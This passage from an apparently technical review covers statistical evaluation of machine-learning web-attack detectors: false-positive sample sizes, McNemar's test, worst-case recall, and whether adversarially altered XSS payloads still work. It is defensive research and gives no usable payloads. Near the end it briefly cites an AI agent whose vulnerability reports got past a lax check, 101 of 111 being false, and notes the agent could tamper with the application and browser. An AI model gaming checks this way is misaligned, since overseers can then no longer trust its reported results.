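### How many benign requests a low false positive rate needs

A detector that catches every attack needs a false positive rate of about one in 10,000 for 91 percent of its alarms to be real at one attack per 1,000 requests. To support that rate with 95 percent confidence, it would have to get through about 30,000 benign requests without a false alarm. If it raises any, the test has to be larger:

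| False alarms in the test | Benign requests needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 170,000 |

Planning a test on the assumption of no false alarms is risky. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a tenth of the target, would still raise at least one false alarm in 30,000 requests about a quarter of the time. With 80,000 requests, a study can allow for a few false alarms.

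Estimating recall usually takes fewer examples than estimating a false positive rate. Anglin calculates that 314 attacks are enough to estimate a recall of 95 percent to within 2.5 percentage points. That margin would be too wide to be useful for a false positive rate, because 2.5 percent of a million benign requests is 25,000 false alarms.

### Comparing two detectors with McNemar's test

When two detectors are tested on the same requests, comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores whether they got the same requests wrong. Requests that both get right, or both get wrong, don't show which detector is better, so McNemar's test uses only those that exactly one gets right. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that earlier researchers preferred it to a test of the difference between two proportions.

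Let b be the number of requests that only the first detector gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the detectors are equally good, each of these b + c requests is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

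Musoke and colleagues used the exact version of the test to compare their ensemble, at 99.81 percent, with a support vector machine at 99.82 percent. The ensemble made 12 errors and the support vector machine made 11. The recall they report implies that the support vector machine missed four attacks and raised seven false alarms. However many errors the two share, the number made only by the ensemble is one more than the number made only by the support vector machine. The test treats each of these unshared errors as a coin toss, and a difference of one is the most even split possible for an odd number of tosses, so the p-value is 1, as they report.

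A new detector that made no new errors would have to correct at least six of the support vector machine's 11 errors for the improvement to be significant at the 5 percent level. Five corrections would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, and six would give 0.031. With six corrections, the new detector's accuracy would be 99.92 percent, so this test set leaves little room for a measurable improvement.

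Gradient boosting made 27 errors on the same queries, compared with 11 for the support vector machine. This larger difference is significant however many errors the two detectors share, but the evidence is much stronger if they mostly fail on the same queries. The p-value is 0.014 if they share no errors and 0.00003 if gradient boosting also made all 11 of the support vector machine's errors.

A high p-value doesn't prove that two detectors are equally good, because a comparison on a small test set often misses real differences. In a worked example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), McNemar's test would detect an improvement about 25 percent of the time with 500 test items and nearly 80 percent with 2,000.

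### Why the true uncertainty is usually larger

These calculations assume that the test examples are independent and that the researchers fixed the detector before seeing the results, but either assumption can fail in practice.

Near-duplicates within the test set break the first assumption, even if none of them appear in the training set. If a detector catches one payload, it will probably catch five near-copies of it, so the copies add little evidence. For this reason, *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), which compares tools that search for leaked passwords and keys, treats samples of the same credential type as repetitions and runs its significance test on the ten types rather than on individual samples.

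Anglin gives a general correction. If examples come in groups of average size B, divide the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here ρ measures how alike a detector's results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 901 XSS attacks came in groups of five that a detector always treats alike, the design effect would be 5 and the effective sample size about 180. The miss rate could then be as high as 1.7 percent instead of 0.33 percent. A test with no misses gives no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each group as one example.

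Choosing the best model by its test score also makes the result look too good. If ten detectors each have a true false positive rate of one in 300, and each is tested on its own sample of 902 benign requests, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one raises no false alarms. A researcher who reports only that one would seem to have found a better detector. Using the same test set for all ten usually makes this less likely, because their errors overlap, but the chosen model's score will still tend to be too high. The best remedy is to choose on validation data and run only the chosen model on the test set. If it's too late for that, the upper limit on the error rate can be raised to allow for the selection. For the best of ten models, replacing 3/n with 5.3/n keeps the overall confidence at 95 percent or more.

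Small gains from tuning deserve the same suspicion. Musoke and colleagues report that tuning raised their ensemble's accuracy from 99.79 to 99.81 percent, a difference of one query.

Scores can also vary between training runs. Neural networks usually start from random values, so retraining one on the same data gives a somewhat different detector. A confidence interval from one run therefore describes only that detector, not the training method. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a comparison of tools that look for security flaws in code, acknowledges that its intervals can't measure variation between runs because each configuration was run only once.

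Resampling the test examples and repeating the training with different random seeds can lead to different conclusions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection detectors, tested the effect of adding difficult benign examples to the training data, using five random seeds. For one detector, the result fell by 0.071 on average. Resampling the test examples suggested that the change was real, but two tests across the five runs gave p-values of 0.13 and 0.125. With only five runs, one of those tests could not have given a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five results had changed in the same direction.

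### PayloadSemBench and the cost of careful labels

People build small test sets mainly because good labels are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, built PayloadSemBench, a web attack benchmark with 240 payloads. They took 100 attacks from public collections, had language models write 100 disguised variants, and wrote 40 benign requests themselves. They then submitted every payload to deliberately vulnerable practice applications and recorded what happened.

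Of the 200 attack payloads, 174 worked or at least showed the expected mechanism, nine failed, and 17 couldn't be verified in those applications. If the payloads had been labelled from their source alone, all 200 would have counted as working attacks. Three specialists also scored each payload's intent and severity. Their agreement on intent was poor at first, so they revised their scoring rules, and a fourth expert later rechecked 200 entries.

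The 240 payloads were labelled with unusual care, but they are too few to rank similar models. Four language models identified the attack type with 93.1 to 94.8 percent accuracy, a difference of only four payloads. When Sun and colleagues ran each model a second time, two to four of its answers changed. On a separate set of 180 records, some of them from real firewall alerts, GLM 5.2 tied for last after tying for first on the payloads.

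A second experiment tested detectors on 117 working attacks and 75 benign requests. ModSecurity with the OWASP rules wrongly flagged 15 of the benign requests, or 20 percent, with an interval of 12.5 to 30.4 percent. The four language models each flagged between 21 and 30. Even this small sample was enough to reveal these very high false positive rates. Burp Suite flagged none, but 75 requests are too few to confirm a low false positive rate. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 4 percent, or 40,000 false alarms per million benign requests.

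The attack results show how McNemar's test works with few examples. GLM 5.2 caught 115 attacks and Burp Suite caught 104, with a p-value below 0.001. That is only possible if GLM 5.2 caught every attack Burp Suite caught, plus 11 more. The OWASP rules caught 113, which gave a p-value of 0.022 against Burp Suite. But Sun and colleagues made several comparisons, which made it more likely that some would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.124, which isn't significant.

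In large datasets, wrong labels tend to cause more uncertainty than sampling error does, and adding more requests labelled in the same way wouldn't fix that. On 100,000 test requests, sampling error around an accuracy of 99.25 percent is only about 0.05 percentage points, but wrong labels like those in SR-BH could mean the true accuracy is about five points lower.

Researchers can avoid part of the trade-off by treating the two classes differently. Measuring recall requires verified attacks, but a few hundred can give a useful estimate. To measure the false positive rate, researchers can run the detector on a large sample of ordinary traffic and have experts check only the requests it flags. If it flags 40 of 100,000 requests, experts check 40 instead of all 100,000. This works when attacks are rare in that traffic, because counting the missed ones as benign then barely changes the false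 positive rate.

### What a larger sample can't fix

A confidence interval covers only new examples from the same source as the test set. Anglin suggests asking whether a classifier will have to handle texts from outside the collection its labelled examples came from. A firewall almost always will, because visitors keep sending new requests and the site changes.

Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad's classifier was cross-validated on about 50,000 requests, so the sampling error was only around 0.1 percentage points. Yet its accuracy was about five points lower on the competition's withheld test set. More training requests from the first source would have narrowed the confidence interval without closing that gap.

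The formulas also treat attacks as random draws, whereas an attacker can keep changing a request until it gets through. Pasini and colleagues' three networks missed none of the 901 attacks in the ordinary test, but more than 96 percent of attacks escaped detection once a program had learned to rewrite them.

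## Robustness to adversarial inputs and why ordinary accuracy does not measure it

Pasini and colleagues' XSS networks detected every attack in the test file, but this perfect recall did not measure how often rewritten attacks would get through, which needs a separate score.

### Worst-case recall

Much of the theory comes from work on image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a common definition of robustness as the model's average loss when each test example is replaced by the input within a small distance of it that the model handles worst. A distance limit makes little sense for web attacks, because a rewritten attack has to work but doesn't have to resemble the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats malware similarly, since malware writers can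 change anything that leaves the harmful function intact.

For a web attack detector, ordinary recall R and worst-case recall Rw are therefore:

R = (1/n) Σ D(xᵢ)

Rw = (1/n) Σ min D(x′), where x′ ranges over V(xᵢ)

- x₁ to xₙ are the n attacks in the test set, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- D(x) is 1 if the detector flags x and 0 if it lets x pass.
- V(xᵢ) is a stated set of variants of attack xᵢ that keep its harmful effect, including xᵢ itself.
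- min takes the lowest value of D in that set, which is 0 if even one variant gets through.

An attack counts toward Rw only if the detector flags every variant of it, so Rw cannot exceed R. A detector that flags everything has a perfect Rw, so the false positive rate still has to appear next to Rw.

The score is undefined until somebody specifies V. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four things to settle: which changes the attacker can make, what behaviour the changed object must preserve, whether it must look plausible to a person, and which kinds of preprocessing it must survive. Plausibility matters less for web requests than for images, because a firewall usually classifies requests before a person sees them. Preprocessing matters a lot, because many firewalls decode and normalize a request before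 they classify it. No program can decide in general whether two pieces of software behave identically, so the paper defines preserved behaviour as passing a chosen set of tests.

### A detector that only measures length

Suppose a detector flags every request longer than some limit and no others. If all the attacks in its test set are longer than the limit and all the benign requests are shorter, the detector has 100 percent recall, no false alarms and an AUC of 1.

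Suppose every attack has a shorter variant with the same effect, and V includes it. The detector misses that variant each time, so every V(xᵢ) contains an input for which D is 0, and worst-case recall is zero. A larger test set from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because its attacks would be long too.

Testing random variants might not reveal this weakness either. If each attack has 1,000 variants and only one is short enough to evade the detector, a researcher who picks one variant of each attack at random will measure a recall of about 99.9 percent, even though worst-case recall is zero.

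Real detectors use much more than length, but the same kind of gap between R and Rw appears whenever a feature correlates with attacks in a dataset and an attacker can change it without breaking the attack.

### The argument from accuracy to robustness

Few papers spell out why a high score should mean that a detector will resist attackers. The argument would have to go something like this:

1. The detector flags 99.74 percent of the attacks in a test set.
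2. The test set is a fair sample from some source of attacks, so the detector would flag about the same share of new attacks from that source.
3. The attacks that a website receives come from the same source, in the same random way.
4. Therefore the detector will flag about 99.74 percent of the attacks on the website.

The score is calculated by counting correct and incorrect classifications on the test set. Near-duplicates or wrong labels can make the test set an unfair sample of its source, but better data can fix this. Using the score to measure robustness also assumes that an attacker's inputs resemble random draws from that source, a problem that better data can't fix.

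*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives two reasons why ordinary accuracy does not measure robustness to adversarial inputs. Attackers can choose unusual inputs that the source of the test data would rarely produce. They can also find one input that works and send it repeatedly, so their requests aren't independent of one another. For example, Musoke and colleagues' stacked ensemble missed six attacks in its test. An attacker who has one of those six, and a site where it works, can keep sending it unchanged, and the detector's recall on that attacker's requests will be zero.

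Data from an unfamiliar site and adaptive attacks both break the assumption that future inputs will resemble the test data. Researchers can collect data from a new site, but an adaptive attacker's inputs don't exist until there is a detector to adapt to. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if a method of producing attacks ignores the detector, it defines a fixed distribution, so a defender can gather examples and train on them, but if the method depends on the detector, retraining the detector changes the attacks. Goodfellow concludes that the defender usually wins when the attacker has to move first, and that defence is extremely difficult when the defender has to move first. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, Biggio (2024) concludes that researchers have to simulate evasion against the specific system, because previously collected data can't be relied on to cover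 it.

High recall is necessary for good worst-case recall, but experience with other models suggests it is not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues note that an adversary can often push a model with better-than-human accuracy down to the level of random guessing. It is therefore only a reasonable first guess that a detector with 99.7 percent recall has learned what attacks look like and will recognise many variants.

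### Four tests that papers call robustness

Researchers use the word robustness for at least four kinds of test, and a good result supports a different claim in each case.

The mildest test damages inputs at random, for instance by deleting words or adding noise. A detector that does well on it should cope with garbled or cut-off requests, but random damage is unlikely to expose a rare weakness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

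Other researchers change the numbers inside the detector, such as an embedding or an intermediate probability. This is quick because they can calculate which change would do the most damage. But there may be no request that produces the altered numbers, and rewriting a real request may change other numbers that the test left alone. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that for malware, only attacks on the actual programs represent the threat accurately. Pierazzi and colleagues modified real Android apps and evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

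Internal tests remain popular because realistic ones are slow. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as unrealistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained detectors on unrealistic examples, then tested them with realistic attacks. The training protected a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), gave text classifiers limited protection and didn't help malware detectors. Extra unrealistic examples made little difference. The training worked when the unrealistic changes moved examples in the same direction as the realistic ones, and about as far. An internal test can therefore sometimes replace a realistic one, but only a comparison with realistic attacks can show whether it does.

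A third approach is to apply a fixed list of rewrites to the attacks themselves, check that the rewritten attacks still work, and measure recall on them. The result is also an upper limit on worst-case recall for any larger set that includes those rewrites, because adding variants cannot raise the minimum. The list doesn't depend on the detector, so developers can train on it. A high score after such training is weak evidence about other rewrites.

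The hardest test uses an attacker, human or automated, who adapts to the detector. Carlini and colleagues call this the most important part of any paper on a defence, and describe resistance to non-adaptive attacks as "necessary but not sufficient". One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. Passing the test gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a better attacker might succeed, so the result is only as convincing as the effort put into the attack. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that three follow-up studies had already shown to be weaker than first reported.

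### The stacked ensemble: 99.77 percent or 96.38 percent

Musoke and colleagues' August 2026 paper on the stacked ensemble includes two of these tests, with quite different results.

The small neural network that makes the ensemble's final decision has six inputs, a benign and an attack probability from each of the three classifiers. The researchers shifted each input by up to 0.10 in the direction calculated to most increase the network's error. Accuracy fell from 99.81 to 99.77 percent, as errors rose from 12 to about 14 on 6,184 queries.

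An attacker cannot set those probabilities directly. Each classifier's two probabilities add up to 1, so some shifted combinations may be impossible. A real rewrite could also move a classifier's attack probability from 0.99 to 0.01, far outside the limit of 0.10. The final network had trained on shifts of the same kind and size. A good result was therefore likely, particularly if most of the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1.

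Musoke and colleagues state this limit themselves. They write that the test covers "a synthetic perturbation of an internal representation" and not an attempt at evasion through the query, and they leave stronger attacks to future work. They then ran the more relevant test, using five kinds of rewrite on all 2,291 attack queries in the test set. Here are the results for the ensemble and for the support vector machine, the best single classifier, with the number of misses worked out from the recall:

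| Version of the attacks | Ensemble recall | Ensemble misses | Support vector machine recall | Support vector machine misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.74% | 6 | 99.83% | 4 |
| Two kinds of rewrite | 99.74% | 6 | 99.83% | 4 |
| Two other kinds | 99.17% | 19 | 99.61% | 9 |
| The most effective kind | 96.38% | 83 | 97.21% | 64 |

Two kinds of rewrite had no effect because DistilBERT discards the changes they make before it produces an embedding. The most effective kind multiplied the ensemble's misses by almost 14.

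Worst-case recall over the rewrites tried is at most 96.38 percent, assuming the rewritten queries still work as attacks. It could be lower because an attacker can pick whichever version gets through. It is exactly 96.38 percent if the 83 missed attacks include all the other misses. If the groups of 6, 19, 19 and 83 missed attacks don't overlap at all, the detector misses some version of 127 attacks, and worst-case recall is 94.5 percent. Averaging recall over the original queries and the five rewrites would give 99.0 percent, which hides this weakness.

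The support vector machine kept a higher recall throughout, although it had no special training against attacks. Musoke and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble has no advantage at the level of real queries. Elsewhere they overstate the result by claiming that the internal tests indicate robustness to "deliberate evasion". Their own tests with rewritten queries contradict that claim, and even those rewrites weren't adaptive, because nobody adjusted them after seeing which queries the detector caught.

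### One graph model, several verdicts

In their BERT-GNN paper, also from August 2026, Musoke and colleagues first removed about 10 percent of the tokens at random from 99 attack queries and measured how much the estimated probability of an attack changed. The average change was 0.0037, and the change was less than 0.01 for 98 percent of the queries.

One query's predicted probability changed by 0.307, which accounts for more than four fifths of the average change across the 99 queries. Musoke and colleagues attribute this to the loss of a critical token. In a test of average stability this is a single outlier, but it would be the most interesting result to an attacker because it suggests that a detector's decision can depend on one token. The test doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit this, because removing a token at random may also stop the attack from working, in which case the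 detector would be right to give a lower probability of attack.

The paper's conclusion says that the low average "confirmed its robustness to input perturbations". Its other tests give a more complicated picture. The researchers compared the graph model with a version that used BERT alone, repeating the experiment with five random seeds:

| Test | Graph model | BERT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by moderate random noise in the embeddings | 0.62% ± 0.03 | 10.04% |
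| Predictions changed by stronger noise | 3.42% ± 0.30 | 24.85% |
| Recall after one kind of rewrite | 90.08% ± 9.48 | 90.34% |
| Evasion rate when an attacker keeps the best of several attempts | 10.15% ± 9.26 | 8.00% |

The graph model is clearly more robust to random noise, probably because it averages over many tokens and the noise partly cancels out. That advantage disappears in the tests with rewritten queries. When the researchers used full access to the models to calculate the most damaging changes, the graph model was the more vulnerable of the two. Choosing a detector by the noise test alone would therefore mean choosing the wrong one for an attacker with that much access.

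If the large ± values are standard deviations, the attacker in the last row almost never succeeded against some training runs and succeeded perhaps a fifth of the time against others. Yet Musoke and colleagues treat differences in ordinary accuracy of up to 0.08 percentage points as normal variation between seeds. Versions of a detector with nearly the same ordinary accuracy can apparently differ a great deal in how easy they are to evade. The researchers were right to repeat the tests, since some advantages that appeared in single runs turned out to be accidents of the seed.

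Both papers tested the same kind of rewrite, so their results can be roughly compared. Before rewriting, the ensemble's recall was 99.74 percent and BERT-GNN's was 99.39 percent. Afterwards, the ensemble's recall was 99.17 percent and BERT-GNN's averaged about 90 percent. The gap grew from about a third of a percentage point to about nine points, although the papers split the data differently and may have applied the rewrite differently.

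### Automated attacks and persistent attackers

Worst-case recall may seem too strict for everyday use. Much of the hostile traffic a website receives comes from automated scans, which try well-known payloads on thousands of sites without tailoring them. A detector with 99.7 percent ordinary recall is useful against these scans even if a determined person could evade it. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that imperfect malware detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers or make evasion too much work to be worthwhile.

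Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors. It adds that outsiders can't see inside these detectors, which aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries.

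A web application firewall is more exposed to adaptive attacks because an attacker can often tell from the response whether it blocked a request. The attacker can then adapt by changing a blocked request and trying again, which requires no mathematics.

Attackers now have software to do this for them. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. The agency found that these tools work faster than unaided people, search exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had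 found and exploited a SQL injection vulnerability.

The same reporting partly supports the case for ordinary recall. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. If agents mostly send familiar attacks, a detector that recognises such attacks will stop many of them. Neither article reports how often the agents got past a firewall, so the articles don't show that evading learned detectors has become common.

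A given recall provides less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. The ensemble missed 0.26 percent of ordinary attacks. If each attempt has an independent 0.26 percent chance of getting through, 1,000 attempts have a 93 percent chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes that every attempt suits the target site, and a detector's errors aren't really independent. But a tool that learns from each blocked attempt should need fewer tries than one that guesses at random.

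A detector's overall recall in live traffic could stay high even if adaptive attackers always evaded it. Suppose these attackers send 1 percent of attack requests and the detector catches 99.74 percent of the rest. Its recall over all attacks would be 98.7 percent. Goodfellow suggests choosing between models by weighting their accuracy on ordinary and adversarial inputs by how often each is likely to occur, but warns that more vulnerable models may attract more attacks. Counting requests also ignores harm, and one successful break-in can matter more than thousands of blocked scans.

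Site owners can limit the number of attempts. In the example, blocking a source after 20 requests would reduce its chance of success from 93 to about 5 percent, although an attacker with many addresses could start again from each one. Martin reports that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to notice, but the NCSC warns that future ones may focus more on stealth.

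## When an adversarial test is itself valid: a replication on cross-site scripting detectors

An adversarial test can also mislead, usually by making a detector look weaker than it is. Its main measure is the escape rate, the share of altered attacks that the detector classifies as benign. If a researcher replaced every attack in a test set with harmless text, nearly all of the replacements would count as escapes, even though the detector would be right to classify them as benign. A high escape rate therefore needs as much checking as a high accuracy score, because an altered payload is an evasion only if it is still an attack.

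### Escape rates of 92 to 99.95 percent

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *XSS adversarial example attacks based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to alter XSS payloads until a detector let them through. They tried it on three neural networks of their own and two commercial products. Pasini and colleagues, who later replicated the study, list its results:

| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary payloads | Escape rate |
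|---|---|---|
| MLP, a simple neural network | 99.61% | 99.73% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 99.65% | 92.04% |
| CNN, a convolutional network | 99.76% | 99.24% |
| XSSChop (commercial) | 99.14% | 98.46% |
| SafeDog (commercial) | 98.47% | 99.95% |

Four of the five detectors had an accuracy above 99 percent, and even the most resistant one missed 92 percent of the altered payloads. But Chen and colleagues didn't check whether those payloads still worked. Nobody else could check either, because the code, the models and the detectors' training data weren't public, and requests for them went unanswered.

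Pasini and colleagues therefore rebuilt the experiment with Mereani and Howe's public payloads and the same three types of network, which detected every attack in the ordinary test. They gave the attacking program the half of the attacks they had set aside. Because training an attacker involves chance, they trained ten against each network and averaged the results. The average escape rates ranged from 98.25 to 99.73 percent, close to the original figures except for the LSTM, whose rate was 6.58 points higher than before.

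This agreement made it unlikely that the first result was due to a quirk of one dataset. It couldn't show that the result had been interpreted correctly, because the replication used the same method and would share any flaws in it.

### Checking whether a payload is still an attack

Pasini and colleagues wrote an automatic validity check to look for such a flaw. It inserts a payload into a standard web page and tests whether this changes the page's structure, which is the tree of elements (such as headings, links and scripts) that a browser builds from the page's code. Ordinary text doesn't change the structure, so the check labels a payload malicious if it does.

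The ruin rate is the share of supposedly malicious payloads that the check no longer recognises as attacks. For a set M of such payloads,

RR(M) = 1 − (1/|M|) Σ O(m)

where |M| is the number of payloads in the set and O(m) is 1 if the check recognises payload m as an attack and 0 if it doesn't. If the check recognises 90 payloads out of 100, the ruin rate is 10 percent.

After the researchers cleaned the dataset with this check, the remaining attacks had a ruin rate of zero, both as written and after the detector had prepared them for the network. Any ruined payloads found later must therefore have resulted from the alterations or from how the preparation handled those alterations.

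That preparation, called preprocessing, limits the vocabulary to the most common tenth of the tokens in the data. It replaces all other tokens with the same blank marker, so the network can't distinguish between them.

Pasini and colleagues applied the check to both versions of each payload that escaped detection: the original text, which a website would receive, and the preprocessed text, which the network classifies. They then repeated the experiment with a validity requirement that an altered payload remain recognisable as an attack after preprocessing.

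| Average over ten attackers | LSTM | MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original method** | | | |
| Escape rate | 98.62% | 99.73% | 98.25% |
| Ruin rate as written | 6.34% | 7.07% | 6.36% |
| Ruin rate after preprocessing | 97.31% | 97.84% | 92.57% |
| Tokens replaced by a blank | 47.49% | 44.76% | 43.85% |
| **Validity enforced** | | | |
| Escape rate | 98.13% | 97.37% | 96.89% |
| Ruin rate after preprocessing | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.08% |
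| Tokens replaced by a blank | 1.73% | 2.30% | 1.90% |

### What the original method measured

Of the escaping payloads, 6 to 7 percent failed the check as written. Counting those as failed evasions would lower the escape rates modestly, to about 92 percent.

After preprocessing, however, 93 to 98 percent failed. Nearly half of their tokens had become blanks, compared with around 6 percent for unaltered payloads. In most cases the network was classifying text that no longer contained the attack, so "benign" was a fairly reasonable label. The escape rate was meant to measure how well three neural networks recognise disguised attacks, but it mostly measured the effect of the small vocabulary they shared, so replacing one network with a better one would have made little difference.

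Pasini and colleagues point out that these evasions would still work in practice. The website receives the payload as written, with nothing blanked out, so an attack that the detector misses because of poor preprocessing still reaches the site intact. The figure of about 92 percent is therefore the relevant one for somebody running one of these detectors, but it is nearly useless to a researcher who wants to know whether neural networks can learn to recognise altered attacks.

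How easily the defender could fix the problem also matters. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that fragile features are usually the first to change when somebody improves a model, so an attack that doesn't depend on them is stronger evidence of weakness. Pasini and colleagues suggest that a defender could reject payloads with an unusually high share of unknown tokens. They didn't test how many benign requests this would block, and it could be many. In their preliminary experiments, they built the vocabulary from one dataset and tested on another, and preprocessing ruined more than 60 percent of the attacks before anyone had altered them. Benign requests from an unfamiliar site might contain just as many unknown tokens.

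### The conclusion survived

With validity enforced, the escape rates fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, to between 96.89 and 98.13 percent. The paper puts the loss at less than 2 percent, which is true of the average but not of the MLP. Almost none of the escaping payloads failed the check after preprocessing. Their share of unknown tokens was about 2 percent, lower than for unaltered payloads, so a rule against unknown tokens wouldn't have stopped them. If these payloads work, the networks' worst-case recall is at most about 3 percent, compared with an ordinary recall of 100 percent.

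Pasini writes in *New publication in JSS!*, a summary of the study's lessons, that hidden flaws in testing can "make attacks appear more effective than they actually are". That describes the original measurement, but the corrected attackers were almost as effective. Chen and colleagues were right that networks of this kind are easy to evade, although their experiment wasn't good evidence for it.

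A simpler correction would have given the opposite answer. If Pasini and colleagues had kept the first set of attackers and thrown out every escaping payload that failed the check after preprocessing, the networks would have looked highly robust. Multiplying each escape rate by the share of payloads that survived gives 2.7 percent for the LSTM, 2.2 percent for the MLP and 7.3 percent for the CNN. But the first attackers had found an easy way past the detectors and were not pushed to find another. When that way no longer counted, new attackers found other ways nearly every time.

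The same problem may affect a study of network intrusion detectors. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) applied seven standard attack methods to records of network connections. Up to 80.3 percent of the altered records were invalid, because their values contradicted one another or broke the rules of the network protocol. Removing these records reduced the researchers' measure of the attacks' severity by 52 to 99.8 percent for most methods. The unfiltered figures do exaggerate the danger, but the filtered figures may understate it, because the researchers removed invalid records only after the attacks had finished and the attacks did not search within the rules.

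Attacks can succeed much less often when their changes must be valid from the start. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied two attacks that fool text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. The altered sentences often changed meaning, and 38 percent of the changes introduced grammatical errors. With stricter limits on meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points. The XSS attackers may have lost so little because a web payload can look strange as long as it works, whereas few words have several synonyms that fit a sentence perfectly.

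*NetGuise* (2026), a study of disguising network traffic from censors' classifiers, reports the share of altered traffic that is valid separately and normally counts invalid traffic as a failed evasion. The separate figure helps readers tell whether a low success rate comes from a strong classifier or from an attack that often produces invalid traffic.

### Limits of the replication

The corrected escape rates depend on a single validity check, which parses the page's code and compares its structure without running any scripts. If an altered payload still added an element to the page, the check would count it as an attack even if its script no longer worked. The check might also reject real attacks that fail in the standard page but work on another site. Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that a different check could give different ruin rates.

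The second experiment also reports ruin rates only after preprocessing. Preprocessing standardises the text, so it might occasionally repair a payload that wouldn't work as written. If the ruin rates before preprocessing were the same as in the first experiment, the escape rates would be between 90 and 92 percent, and the networks would still be very easy to evade.

A program that searches for inputs that pass a check may also find inputs that exploit the check's mistakes. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which an AI agent looked for XSS vulnerabilities in 27 web applications. A check that only looked for a script running in a browser accepted 111 of the agent's reports, of which 10 were real. A much stricter procedure accepted 14, all of them real. That agent could tamper with the application and the browser, which the XSS attackers couldn't do, so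 the share of false successes in their results is probably much smaller. Running a sample of the payloads that evaded detection in a real browser would show how many work, because the attackers hadn't adapted to that test.

The replication covers one dataset and three small networks that share the same preprocessing. Pasini and colleagues had no access to the two commercial products, so nobody knows how many of the original evasions of XSSChop and SafeDog were valid. They also report only averages over the ten attackers, not how much individual attackers varied. They argue that drawing the attacks for both the detectors and the attackers from one dataset should have made the attackers' task harder, because the detectors had trained on very similar payloads.

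### Payloads rewritten by a language model

Gabbireddy and Saha (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection*, used a stricter check. They ran each original payload and its rewritten version in a controlled browser and recorded the visible effects, such as pop-up alerts, network requests and errors. A rewritten payload passed only if its recorded effects matched the original's.

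Most rewritten payloads did not behave like the originals. A language model without special training preserved the behaviour of 15 payloads out of 100, and a version trained on successful examples preserved 22 out of 100. The exact 95 percent confidence intervals are about 9 to 24 percent and 14 to 31 percent, so the improvement could be due to chance. Fixed rewriting rules, applied two at a time, did better, preserving the behaviour of 88 out of 200 (44 percent), but the rate ranged from 3 to 77 percent depending on the combination of rules.

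In the browser check, 56 percent of the rule-based payloads failed, while only 6 to 7 percent of the escaping payloads in the replication failed as written. The studies altered payloads differently, so the gap doesn't show how many broken payloads a structural check lets through. The browser check would also reject a payload that still attacks but causes a new error. It could pass a broken rewrite if the original had no visible effect in the test browser, because a rewrite that does nothing would match it, and Gabbireddy and Saha don't describe removing such originals.

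They don't name the language model either. Miczek, Gabbireddy and Saha (2025), in *Leveraging LLM to Strengthen ML-Based Cross-Site Scripting Detection*, used one with 60 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Newer models might preserve behaviour far more often.

The 2025 study shows how much it can matter when we don't know how many payloads were broken by being altered. A random forest caught 99.6 percent of ordinary XSS payloads but only 52.3 percent after standard tools had altered them. Miczek and colleagues don't say how many of the tool-altered payloads still worked. They ran the language model's rewrites in a browser, but report only that "many" still worked.

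Suppose a share v of the altered payloads still work, and the detector flags a share R of all of them. Its recall on the working ones is then somewhere between

max(0, (R − (1 − v)) / v) and min(1, R / v)

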